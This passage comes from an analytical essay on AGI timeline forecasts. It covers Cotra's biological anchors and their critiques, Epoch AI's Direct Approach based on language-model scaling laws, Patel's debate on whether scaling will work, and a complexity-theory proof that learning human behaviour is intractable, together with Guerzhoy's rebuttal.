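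He wrote the objection as a dialogue in which Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the report, replies to him. One reply is that the model already includes a rate of algorithmic progress, which readers can raise if they expect faster progress. Another is that the method would also have pointed to about 2050 if applied in earlier years, so its date doesn't automatically stay 30 years ahead. The first reply is only partly convincing, because a steady rate can represent many small improvements but not an idea that makes a completely different kind of system possible.

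The steady rate has described events fairly well so far, provided it is set high enough. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review finds no change since 2020 large enough to make the framework useless. The biggest change was the move in 2024 to models that spend more computation on each answer. But Yudkowsky was right that the framework leaned towards late dates. If deep learning would take until the 2050s to produce AGI, researchers had decades to find a better method, and if it would take less time, AGI would come sooner anyway. This fits Karnofsky's view that the anchors are better for setting bounds than for picking a year.

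Nostalgebraist's complaint about Moore's law, mentioned earlier with the evolution anchor, was part of a broader argument that, despite all the biology, Cotra's date depends on a few growth rates, some of which she had barely studied. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* likewise notes that she spent most of her time on the computing requirement, whose distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending.

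A forecasting tournament in 2022 provided a good test of this complaint. The participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and about 30 of them answered each of the relevant questions. Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model and left her requirement unchanged:

| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
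| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Enough computing by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date | 2050 | About 2090 |

(Hadshar's 2.5 years for spending averages over a longer period than the two years that Cotra assumed up to 2040.)

The date moved by 40 years even though the biological assumptions stayed the same. Assumptions about spending made the biggest difference, and the superforecasters badly underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which was already too low in mid-2023. The cost of leading runs has doubled about every seven months since 2020.

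Astral Codex Ten never fully understood the complaint about Moore's law, because every forecast rests on background assumptions, but it concedes that nostalgebraist was right about the growth rates. The main error turned out to be the rate for algorithms, which he had mentioned almost in passing. The computing requirement still matters despite his objection. Covering the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long horizons would take almost 13 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and seven years at 10.7-fold growth.

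Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the framework but thought its results were too certain, because Cotra used wide distributions for the computing requirement but single values for quantities such as how quickly computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he assumed faster algorithmic progress and estimated that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. He added some weight to later dates to account for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out.

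The rough calculation above supports him. If the annual gain from algorithms is anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold, the medium-horizon date ranges from about 2032 to 2041, before counting any other uncertainty. Cotra did publish more aggressive and more conservative versions of her forecast, along with a spreadsheet in which readers could change every input. But her main forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current median.

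### Later estimates of the requirement

Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's approach but added a feedback loop in which AI systems take on part of AI research. This speeds up the development of better algorithms and chips, which makes the next systems more capable. According to Astral Codex Ten, adding the loop moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. By default, the model assumes that automating all economic work would require 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

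In 2025 John Crox updated the model, moving its date for full automation from 2040 to around 2030. Better data on growth, to which Astral Codex Ten attributes the change, accounts for only about half of it. Raising the growth rate of effective compute from 2.5-fold a year to the measured rate of about twelvefold moved the date to late 2034. The rest of the change came from cutting the compute requirement to 2e32 FLOP.

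The update lowered the requirement by assuming that the best models of late 2024, at roughly 1e27 FLOP of effective compute, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 2.5%, a little over five orders of magnitude remain, which puts the requirement at 2e32 FLOP. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, reaching that would take just under five years.

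The 2.5% figure is a judgement based on a few tests, and the result is sensitive to it. A more aggressive version, with 10% of tasks already automatable, a smaller gap and no slowdown in growth, predicted full automation by the end of 2026, which has not happened. A conservative version, with 1% of tasks already automatable, a wider gap and slower growth, predicted it for the mid-2030s.

The 2025 economic model GATE, however, uses a requirement of 10^36.5 (about 3e36) FLOP, some 16,000 times the updated figure. This lies between Cotra's medium- and long-horizon anchors. Effective compute would take about three and a half years to grow 16,000-fold if it grew fifteenfold a year, but more than seven at the 3.6-fold annual growth assumed in 2020.

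Growth in effective compute can continue only if somebody can carry out the physical training runs. Dividing Cotra's medians by ten years of algorithmic gains gives the physical FLOP that each anchor would require in 2030:

| Anchor | Gain of 1.3× a year | Gain of 1.57× a year | Gain of 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 7e26 | 1e26 | 2e23 |
| Short horizon | 7e29 | 1e29 | 2e26 |
| Genome | 2e32 | 3e31 | 5e28 |
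| Medium horizon | 2e33 | 3e32 | 5e29 |
| Long horizon | 7e36 | 1e36 | 2e33 |
| Evolution | 7e39 | 1e39 | 2e36 |

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the 3e28 to 1e30 FLOP projected for the largest training run in 2030 would be enough for the medium-horizon anchor, and Cotra gives 65% of her weight to the anchors within reach. At the slower rate Patel and Han measured in small runs, only the lifetime and short-horizon anchors are within reach, and she gives those 25%. Whether a brain-sized network can be trained by 2030 therefore depends more on algorithmic progress than on how many chips the industry can produce.

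Some of the lowest compute estimates have already been tested. If training methods have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times the lifetime anchor's median, yet it did not produce a transformative model. Repeating Cotra's adjustment for compute levels that companies can already afford would now remove much of the probability from the lifetime anchor and some from the short-horizon anchor, shifting it to anchors that require more compute.

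Training with the long horizon remains infeasible even at the fastest rate in the table. It would need 2e33 physical FLOP in 2030, about 200 times the limit that data movement sets in Erdil's model.

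## Scaling language models until their text passes for human

Biological anchors are hard to test because they estimate what transformative AI would need and make no predictions about the weaker systems that come before it. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) instead starts from measurements of language models. Its method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, estimates the training compute a model would need before an expert could no longer tell its writing from a person's. The method assumes that a model whose work nobody can distinguish from an expert's must be at least as competent as the expert. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, relies on the same assumption.

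### From prediction error to a length of text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its error on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a token it considered 20% likely adds an error of 1.6. In 2022 DeepMind trained about 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their average error, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

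error = E + A / *N*^α + B / *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, but *E* stays the same. Barnett and Besiroglu interpret *E* as the unpredictability of human writing, since even a perfect predictor can't always get an author's next word right.

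The remaining error, the part above E, then measures how much the model's text differs from human text. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, works out how small it can be for a given training compute *C*, if the developer divides the compute between parameters and data in the best way:

remaining error = 1070 / *C*^0.154

GPT-4, with about 2e25 FLOP, would have a remaining error of 0.14 per token.

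The next step is to imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write any given word. The judge starts with even odds and reads one token at a time. If a person would have written the next word with a probability of 2% and the model with 1%, the odds that the text is human double. Some words point the other way, but in human text the logarithm of the odds rises on average by the remaining error with each token. A judge who stops at odds of 10 to 1 therefore needs about:

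tokens = ln 10 / remaining error = 2.3 / remaining error

For GPT-4 this gives 17 tokens, roughly one sentence. Real judges notice far less, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide each update by a "slowdown factor". A judge with a slowdown of 10 needs ten times as much text, so GPT-4 would pass for human for about 170 tokens, or 150 words.

### From a length of text to training compute

The required length depends on the task. Barnett and Besiroglu chose scientific research, because automating it would probably transform the economy, and used the length of a scientific paper as a guide. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* puts the average paper at 5,600 tokens. With a slowdown of 10, the calculation is:

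remaining error = 10 × 2.3 / 5,600 = 0.0041

*C* = (1070 / 0.0041)^(1/0.154) ≈ 1.5e35 FLOP

The exponent 1/0.154 is about 6.5, so passing for human over twice the length takes about 90 times the compute. The same exponent applies to the slowdown factor, which makes the result extremely sensitive to how good the judge is:

| Judge's slowdown | Remaining error allowed | Training compute to pass for one paper |
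|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 0.0004 | 5e41 FLOP |
| 10 | 0.004 | 1.5e35 FLOP |
| 53 | 0.02 | 3e30 FLOP |
| 290 | 0.12 | 5e25 FLOP |

The last three values are roughly the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of the distribution Epoch AI used, which came from a poll of its staff. At the low end, Grok 4's training run already used ten times the compute required. At the high end, training would need 300 million times as much compute as Grok 4 used.

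Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to narrow this down. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop once they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. Researchers could then compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number an ideal judge would need.

Liu roughly estimated the slowdown from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. Players guessed correctly 60–70% of the time after reading some 30 to 50 tokens, which implies a slowdown of 5 to 14. That supports the table's higher compute estimates. A trained expert would presumably do better than a casual player, which would raise the requirement further. But the game used several models, and Liu had to assume that all were about as good as GPT-4.

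The scaling law is another source of error. Chinchilla, the model the law is named after, used about 6e23 FLOP, so an estimate of 1.5e35 extends the law across more than eleven orders of magnitude. The remaining error must also fall to about 0.25% of E, and nobody has measured the unpredictability of human writing that precisely. Liu converts E to 0.54 bits per character, while most other methods give around 0.8 for English. Differences in the texts and in how they are split into tokens may explain the gap.

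In 2024 Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit and found that the published constants did not match the data. *Now this is forecasting*, a 2024 explanation of the method, reran a version of Epoch AI's code with corrected constants. The median compute requirement fell from 1e36 to 1e34 FLOP, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044. That version's assumptions about judges and text length differed from those in the published forecast, so the size of the change is more informative than the dates.

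### A forecast with several dates

Epoch AI's forecast uses an 80% interval for text length of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The middle of that range on a log scale is about 21,000 tokens, or almost four papers. At that length and the median slowdown of 53, the formula gives about 2e34 FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

The method gives an upper bound, since developers may find a way to automate research that needs less computing than imitating researchers. Epoch AI therefore moves every estimate two-sevenths of the way towards 1e25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, which reduces 2e34 to about 4e31. It chose the fraction by judgement. It separately lowers the probability of requirements that existing models had already met. Barnett's estimate, given in the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, was similar, at around 1e32 FLOP, give or take three orders of magnitude.

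Whether the requirement could be met by 2030 depends on these adjustments. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year from 2023, Barnett's adjusted estimate of 1e32 falls to about 5e28 physical FLOP by 2030, which is within the range projected for the largest training run. The unadjusted estimate of 2e34 falls only to about 9e30, nine times the most optimistic projection.

The model converts the requirement into a date using assumptions about spending, chips and algorithms, much as Cotra did. In 2023, Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* examined a version with a median of 2036 for transformative AI. Epoch AI then lowered the requirement in July of that year and raised its growth rates for spending and algorithms in October. *Now this is forecasting* reported a median of 2033 in May 2024, and Sarma and colleagues give the same year as of March 2026.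 The results table on Epoch AI's page gives 2029, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084. Because the page and the two reviews disagree, the forecast can be stated no more precisely than "around 2030".

Hadshar put the superforecasters' expectations for spending and algorithms into the model, and the median moved from 2036 to 2065. Spending made the biggest difference, as it had with Cotra's expectations. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. They were asked about a year of economic growth above 15%, so part of the gap may come from doubts that capable AI would speed up the economy that much.

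The median date also depends heavily on the compute requirement. When *Now this is forecasting* multiplied the required length by ten, the median moved from 2033 to 2057. With judges only two to five times slower than ideal, it moved to 2076.

### The argument that scaling would fail

In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used the same arithmetic to show why scaling might fail. He wrote it as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic argues that a model "reliable and smart enough to write a scientific paper" would need 1e35 FLOP, close to the result of the worked example above, and 100,000 times as much data as seemed to be available.

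At 20 tokens per parameter, 1e35 FLOP would train a model with 3e16 parameters on 6e17 tokens. That is over 1,000 times all the text on the indexed web, and the shortage is larger if only high-quality text counts. The Skeptic grants that developers can reuse text, add images and video, and find more efficient algorithms, but expects these measures to help far too little. He estimates that GPT-4-class models had already been trained on as much data as a person would take in during 20,000 years, and they still reasoned poorly.

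Liu reached a similar figure for compute, about 4e34 FLOP for a 4,000-word paper. At GPT-4's training cost per FLOP, this would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. He concluded that the first AGI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT, and that it would need something extra, such as better data or a better design.

Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that his Skeptic was right.

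### Papers from models with far less compute

No model can have had anything close to 1e35 FLOP. Running at peak speed for a year, the 20 million or so H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted as sold by the end of 2025 would perform:

2e7 chips × 1e15 FLOP/s × 3.15e7 seconds ≈ 6e29 FLOP

At that rate, 1e35 FLOP would take about 160,000 years. Even if algorithms had become ten times more efficient in each of the three years since Patel wrote, using the whole stock for a year would have been equivalent to about 6e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, less than 1% of the amount needed.

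Yet models now produce the kind of research found in scientific papers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten open problems, which an unreleased model had found using about $2,000 worth of tokens. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into a form a computer could check. The problems range from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography, and OpenAI says several are of broad interest across mathematics.

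eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said a publicly available Claude model had reproduced about half of the August results within 24 hours, without internet access. A secret training run of extraordinary size therefore does not explain these results. The article also reports that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success.

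Mathematics is also unusually suited to these models, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. A model that proves theorems is not yet an AGI, but the Skeptic's claim was about writing a scientific paper. A model found these results and helped write them up with at least 100,000 times less compute than the Skeptic said a paper would need.

### Why the estimate was too high

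The Skeptic treated a sufficient amount of compute as a necessary one. Barnett and Besiroglu had warned against this, noting that a program can be very good at Go while playing quite unlike a person. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, also described passing for human as sufficient but not necessary. Patel defines the 1e35 in a footnote as the compute needed for a paper-length text indistinguishable from a person's, but in his main text he uses it as the compute a model needs to write a paper at all.

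The difference is large because an ideal judge uses every clue, including ones that have nothing to do with competence. Suppose human authors use "moreover" once in 1,000 words and a model uses it twice as often. Treating words as tokens, this overuse alone adds about 0.0003 to the remaining error, and an ideal judge could identify the model from it after about 7,500 words. Even if the science were flawless, the overuse would account for three quarters of the error that the first row of the table allows for a whole paper. A wrong step in a proof ruins a paper, but it may involve only a few tokens and hardly change the average error.

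Developers also found ways to make models more capable without making them better at predicting human text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. Patel's Believer suggests that once a model succeeds at a task in 1 attempt out of 100, rewarding that attempt might raise the success rate to 10 in 100 and then 90, after which the model can move on to harder tasks. The reward is for solving the task, not for writing as a person would. The model's text may therefore become easier to tell from human writing, which would make the model worse by the Direct Approach's measure.

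Letting a model reason more when it is used has a similar effect. The scaling law includes the number of parameters and training tokens, but not how much a model writes before answering. If a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts and a computer can check each one, then 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing a correct proof. The extra attempts don't change the model or its prediction error, but they increase the computing needed to run it, which a later section covers.

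Patel's Skeptic objected, reasonably for 2023, that nobody had shown reinforcement learning to increase a model's underlying abilities rather than bring out ones it already had. In 2025 a general-purpose OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It worked without tools under the contestants' time limits, and three former medallists graded its proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the company credited advances in reinforcement learning and heavy computation while the model worked. OpenAI has not published enough to separate the two, or to show how much came from better training on text. But the worked example requires a remaining error about 33 times smaller than GPT-4's, and no plausible gain in text prediction since GPT-4 comes close to that.

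### What survives of the data objection

The Skeptic was right that developers can't reach 1e35 FLOP by training ever larger models on human text, since the whole web would support only about 8e28. He also predicted that scaling would stall unless models could generate useful training data. Developers did find a way to make this work, at least for tasks whose answers a computer can check. A model can attempt as many proofs and programs as its developer can pay for, and the checker shows which attempts are worth learning from.

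The objection is stronger where no such checker exists. An experiment in biology may take months to show whether a hypothesis was right, and the value of a business strategy may never become clear. People or other models have to judge the attempts there. Patel's Believer argues that this can work because judging an answer is easier than producing one, so even a model that reasons imperfectly can give useful feedback. But the judge's errors limit what the model being trained can learn, and that model may learn to exploit them.

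Reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, a developer gets about one useful example per 100 attempts, but at one in a billion, almost all the computation is wasted. Models have so far got their initial competence mainly from human text. A shortage of text could therefore still prevent this kind of training from starting on tasks that people have rarely written about, however many chips a laboratory has.

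## The proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

The strongest claim that AGI is infeasible also concerns machines that imitate people. Most of the estimates so far give an amount of computing that growth could in principle supply. In contrast, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical proof that no method can learn to behave like a person from examples with a feasible amount of computing. If the proof applies to real AI development, growth in computing will never be enough, because the amount needed rises faster than any polynomial in the complexity of the situations that the machine must handle.

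The proof does not depend on minds being beyond the reach of computers. Van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her co-authors assume that human thinking is a form of computation. A program that behaves like a person therefore exists, and they ask how hard it is to find. (*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes a different claim, that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems it would have to reproduce.)

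### The engineer's problem

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real developer. She can collect examples of human behaviour at will, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and her program only has to act like a person slightly more often than it would by chance.

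Van Rooij and colleagues call her problem AI-by-Learning. She has a way of drawing examples from a distribution *D* and a limit *K* on the length of her program. She must find a program within that limit, for an algorithm *A*, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here *s* is a situation, written as a string of *n* bits, so *n* measures how complex situations can be. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B_s* is the subset that a person might display in situation *s*. The vertical bars count the members of a set, so |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. ε(n) is the margin over chance, and δ(n) is the probability that the learning works. Both may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one divided by some polynomial in *n*.

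This requirement is very weak. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might display any of ten. A program choosing at random would pick a human-like behaviour 1% of the time. If *n* is 1,000 and ε is 1/*n*², a program meets the requirement by picking one 1.0001% of the time. If δ is also 1/*n*², the learning method may fail to produce such a program 999,999 times out of a million.

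The programs must also be able to express at least simple neural networks, logic circuits or similar machines, which excludes trivial programs. They may all be fast to run, so any difficulty comes from finding the right program, not from using it.

### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof works by showing that a fast solution to Dr. Ingenia's problem would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which is known to be hard. The data in Perfect-vs-Chance are pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold:

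- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size at most *k* predicts *y* from *x* every time.
- **Chance:** no program of size at most *k*, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

With *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 0.5, the limit in the second case is 50.00000003%. The task is to tell which case holds. This can be hard even though the cases are so far apart, because the perfect program may be one of an enormous number of candidates, and the data can look random until somebody finds it. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, a term explained below.

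Now suppose that somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. It would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour. There are only two behaviours, so chance is 1/2. Set the limit *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run the learning method on the data and test the resulting program on fresh pairs.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
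4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

In the chance case, no program of the permitted size can beat 50% by a measurable margin, so the test will almost certainly give the right answer. In the perfect case, a good program exists, and each run finds one that beats chance with probability at least δ. If δ is one in 1,000, 5,000 runs give a 99.3% chance of at least one success. Detecting a margin of 0.1 percentage points reliably might take tens of millions of test pairs. The numbers of runs and test pairs grow only polynomially with *n*, so the procedure is fast if the learning method is fast. But Hirahara's result rules out a fast procedure, so no fast learning method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

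### What NP-hard means for growth in computing

A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the problem's size. In Sudoku, for example, checking a completed grid is easy, but finding the solution seems to require trying many possibilities (Quanta Magazine, 2023). A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Such a method could break today's encryption and automate the proofs of mathematical theorems.

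Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which they write as P ≠ NP, but *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) still treated the question as open in June 2026. The Ingenia Theorem needs the slightly stronger assumption that no such method exists even if it can make random choices.

Known methods for NP-hard problems generally take exponential time in the worst case. The table compares 2ⁿ steps with *n*⁵ steps, which is already a fast-growing polynomial, on the largest data centre running at its peak speed of 1.5e21 steps per second.

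| Size *n* | Time for *n*⁵ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Under a nanosecond | 0.8 microseconds |
| 100 | Under a nanosecond | 27 years |
| 200 | Under a nanosecond | 3e31 years |
| 1,000 | 0.7 microseconds | 2e272 years |

If learning takes 2ⁿ steps, fivefold annual growth in computing raises the largest solvable *n* by only 2.3 a year, so going from 100 to 200 would take 43 years. A one-page description of a situation, with 3,000 characters of 8 bits each, has an *n* of 24,000. Learning to deal with such situations would then take about 10^7,225 steps, which no physical computer could perform.

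However, the theorem doesn't give a number of steps for any particular *n*, so, unlike Cotra's anchors, it can't be compared with a training budget. A polynomial number of steps can also be impractical. At *n* = 1 million, *n*⁵ steps would take the same data centre 21 years.

### Human behaviour is only one distribution

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, replied to the proof in 2024, and a revised version of his reply appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the proof. His main objection concerns the first step of the procedure above, which gives the learning method data from Perfect-vs-Chance. Those data need not relate to people, and van Rooij and colleagues write that the problem has "no special connection to human cognition". To produce the contradiction, the method must succeed on every distribution that Perfect-vs-Chance could supply, including ones that nothing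 in nature resembles, whereas a developer only needs a method that succeeds on human behaviour.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) argues that the proof shows a real limit on learning. Under standard assumptions, there are functions that no efficient method can learn, even though a computer can efficiently generate examples of them. But the proof doesn't show that human behaviour is one of those functions.

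The objection looks correct. Informally, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but the formal problem allows any *D*, and the proof relies on this. If the formal problem covered only human behaviour, the learning method would no longer have to work on the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

In his reply, Guerzhoy applies the same argument to ImageNet, with photographs as the situations and the labels people give them as the behaviours. Nothing in the proof depends on what the bits represent, so it would also show that learning to label photographs is intractable. Yet AlexNet learned to do this in 2012, and ten years later the best network was right 91% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 categories.

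Language models also beat chance by a wide margin. The Chinchilla formula predicts an average error of about 1.83 per token for GPT-4, which corresponds to assigning a probability of about 16% to the token a person actually wrote next. A random guess among tens of thousands of possible tokens would give it less than 0.01%. This does not refute the theorem, which describes what happens as *n* grows without limit, because no result at a fixed size could. For the same reason, the theorem cannot show that a model of some fixed size will fail.

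A learning method can do well on real data because it favours some patterns over others before it sees any examples. Image networks, for example, are often designed on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. This assumption helps with photographs but would hurt on data built to violate it. The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no method beats random guessing when results are averaged over all possible problems. MIRI quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson as saying that citing this theorem to establish limits on AI "is not a promising sign". The Ingenia Theorem is less trivial, because it concerns only data that some short, efficient program could explain perfectly, but it also covers a far wider range of problems than a developer has to solve.

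### Easy cases of hard problems

An NP-hard problem can be easy in most of the cases that people care about, as with the scheduling problems mentioned earlier. Guerzhoy illustrates this with satisfiability, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that a set of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", all hold. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings, and no known method is fast on every set of conditions. But some sets are easy however many variables they have. For example, if each condition can be met by making some variable true, then making every variable true solves the problem.

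Real cases are rarely that simple, but they usually have some structure that a program can use. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, cites a program that turned a satellite-scheduling task into a satisfiability problem with almost 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. There are about 10^6,000,000 ways to set those variables. The program found a solution in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time taken to translate the task, and never had to undo a choice.

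The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is also NP-hard. Yet programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a world tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Approximation alone would not get around the Ingenia Theorem, because the theorem holds even if a program only has to do slightly better than chance. Structure in the data could, because the theorem doesn't cover distributions that are easier than the worst case.

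Protein folding is a similar case. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* notes that the general problem is NP-hard in standard simplified models, but that natural proteins are a small subset of all possible ones. AlphaFold 2 only had to learn that subset. The essay also warns that the fact that natural proteins fold doesn't mean folding is easy in general. Similarly, the success of language models on text doesn't show that every kind of human behaviour is easy to learn.

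### Are current systems only decoys?

Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated the objection that AI systems already seem quite human. They call such systems "decoys". A developer with limited time must use a fast method or stop a slow one early, and by the theorem neither can solve AI-by-Learning. The resulting system may look impressive in casual use, but careful tests will show that it differs from people in kind. They cite studies in which more rigorous tests overturned earlier claims of human-like speech recognition and language ability. They also warn that researchers often treat a better benchmark score as a good match to human behaviour.

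A benchmark does cover only a tiny share of possible situations, and language models still make mistakes that no person would make. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that nobody can call AGI inevitable without a reliable way to build it. But engineers often succeed without a proof that their method will work, so the lack of a proof doesn't show that AGI is infeasible.

The tests don't support the theorem's stronger implication either. Van Rooij and colleagues expect AI systems to be wrong in "exponentially many situations", but a system can be wrong in that many situations and still rarely be wrong. With *n* = 1,000 there are about 1e301 possible situations, so a system that erred in one in a billion would be wrong in 1e292 of them. To support the theorem, the tests would have to show that AI systems can't do better than chance by any useful margin, which is plainly false for many tasks.

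They also argue that developers could not avoid the problem by building one ability at a time. If developers could efficiently learn each ability and then combine them, they would have an efficient way to learn the whole, which the theorem rules out. This argument assumes that learning the whole is intractable, which is the point in dispute.

In 2026 van Rooij and Guest repeated the conclusion in stronger terms in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI. The paper mainly warns psychologists against using AI models as substitutes for human participants or as theories of the mind. That warning doesn't depend on the theorem, because a model can predict behaviour without explaining it, much as tables predicted the tides long before anyone understood them.

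The preprint concedes in a footnote that AI systems may imitate people on "well-circumscribed tasks" and limits the impossibility to general human-level performance. This could be meant to explain ImageNet, but the proof doesn't distinguish between the two, since its situations are just strings of bits. The 2024 paper also applied the theorem to single capacities, including perception. The preprint doesn't cite Guerzhoy, and van Rooij and her co-authors don't seem to have published a direct reply to him.

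### Arguments from complexity in general

A looser argument from complexity theory appears in discussions of how powerful AI could become. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs it from articles by the writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold. According to this argument, most important tasks are NP-hard or worse, so even the best machine can solve only small cases of them, and a much faster machine would gain little because it would solve only slightly larger cases.

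The arithmetic is right for a task that takes exponential time. Naam applied similar reasoning to AI research. If designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of work, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they are, which is 70% of its own level. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and get a mind at 100% of its level. The calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing, although a capable AI might obtain more.

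Small advantages can also matter a lot. In 2016 the best chess program was rated about 476 points above the peak rating of the world champion, Magnus Carlsen. That gap implies an expected score of 94% in a single game, and if every game had a winner, the program would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Chess is hard in Myhrvold's sense, and he uses it as an example of what computers already do well.

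Any limit from complexity theory applies to brains as well as to computers. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, writes that machines would not need to solve NP-hard problems efficiently to surpass people. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people got from evolution. So if a task is intractable, people can't do it either, and an AGI doesn't have to.

The limits do matter in cryptography. Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that computational hardness is a better guide than intelligence to what AI can do. However intelligent an AI is, it may be unable to break a well-designed code. But *Respect the P v NP Problem* observes that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while encryption remains secure. The useful cases of hard problems have turned out to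 be much easier than the cases cryptographers choose for their difficulty.

Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Suppose that no physical process could efficiently produce organisms with human-level language unless P = NP. Since Earth did produce them, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck, but the observation selection effect discussed earlier means that luck remains a possible explanation. Evolution also did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so the argument doesn't bear on the Ingenia Theorem, which covers only learning from such examples. It does count against van Rooij and colleagues' broader conclusion that remaking human cognition in a computer is infeasible by any means. The theorem also doesn't cover emulation, which would use brain scans containing information that no list of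 situations and responses provides.

### What a repaired proof would need

A proof about AGI would need a description of human behaviour precise enough to show that some of that behaviour is hard to learn. Cognitive science has no such description. One could try to prove the result for a smaller set of situations, but would then have to define that set and show that an AGI must master it.

The proof would also have to show that learning is hard for typical examples of human behaviour, which worst-case hardness does not establish. Proofs that learning is hard often rely on cryptographic assumptions or on problems thought to be hard on average. For example, *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) notes that learning to predict finite automata, a simple kind of machine, is hard if RSA encryption is secure. The paper also shows that standard methods cannot derive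 the average-case hardness it relies on from NP-hardness, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. Replacing Perfect-vs-Chance with another NP-hard problem would therefore probably not be enough.

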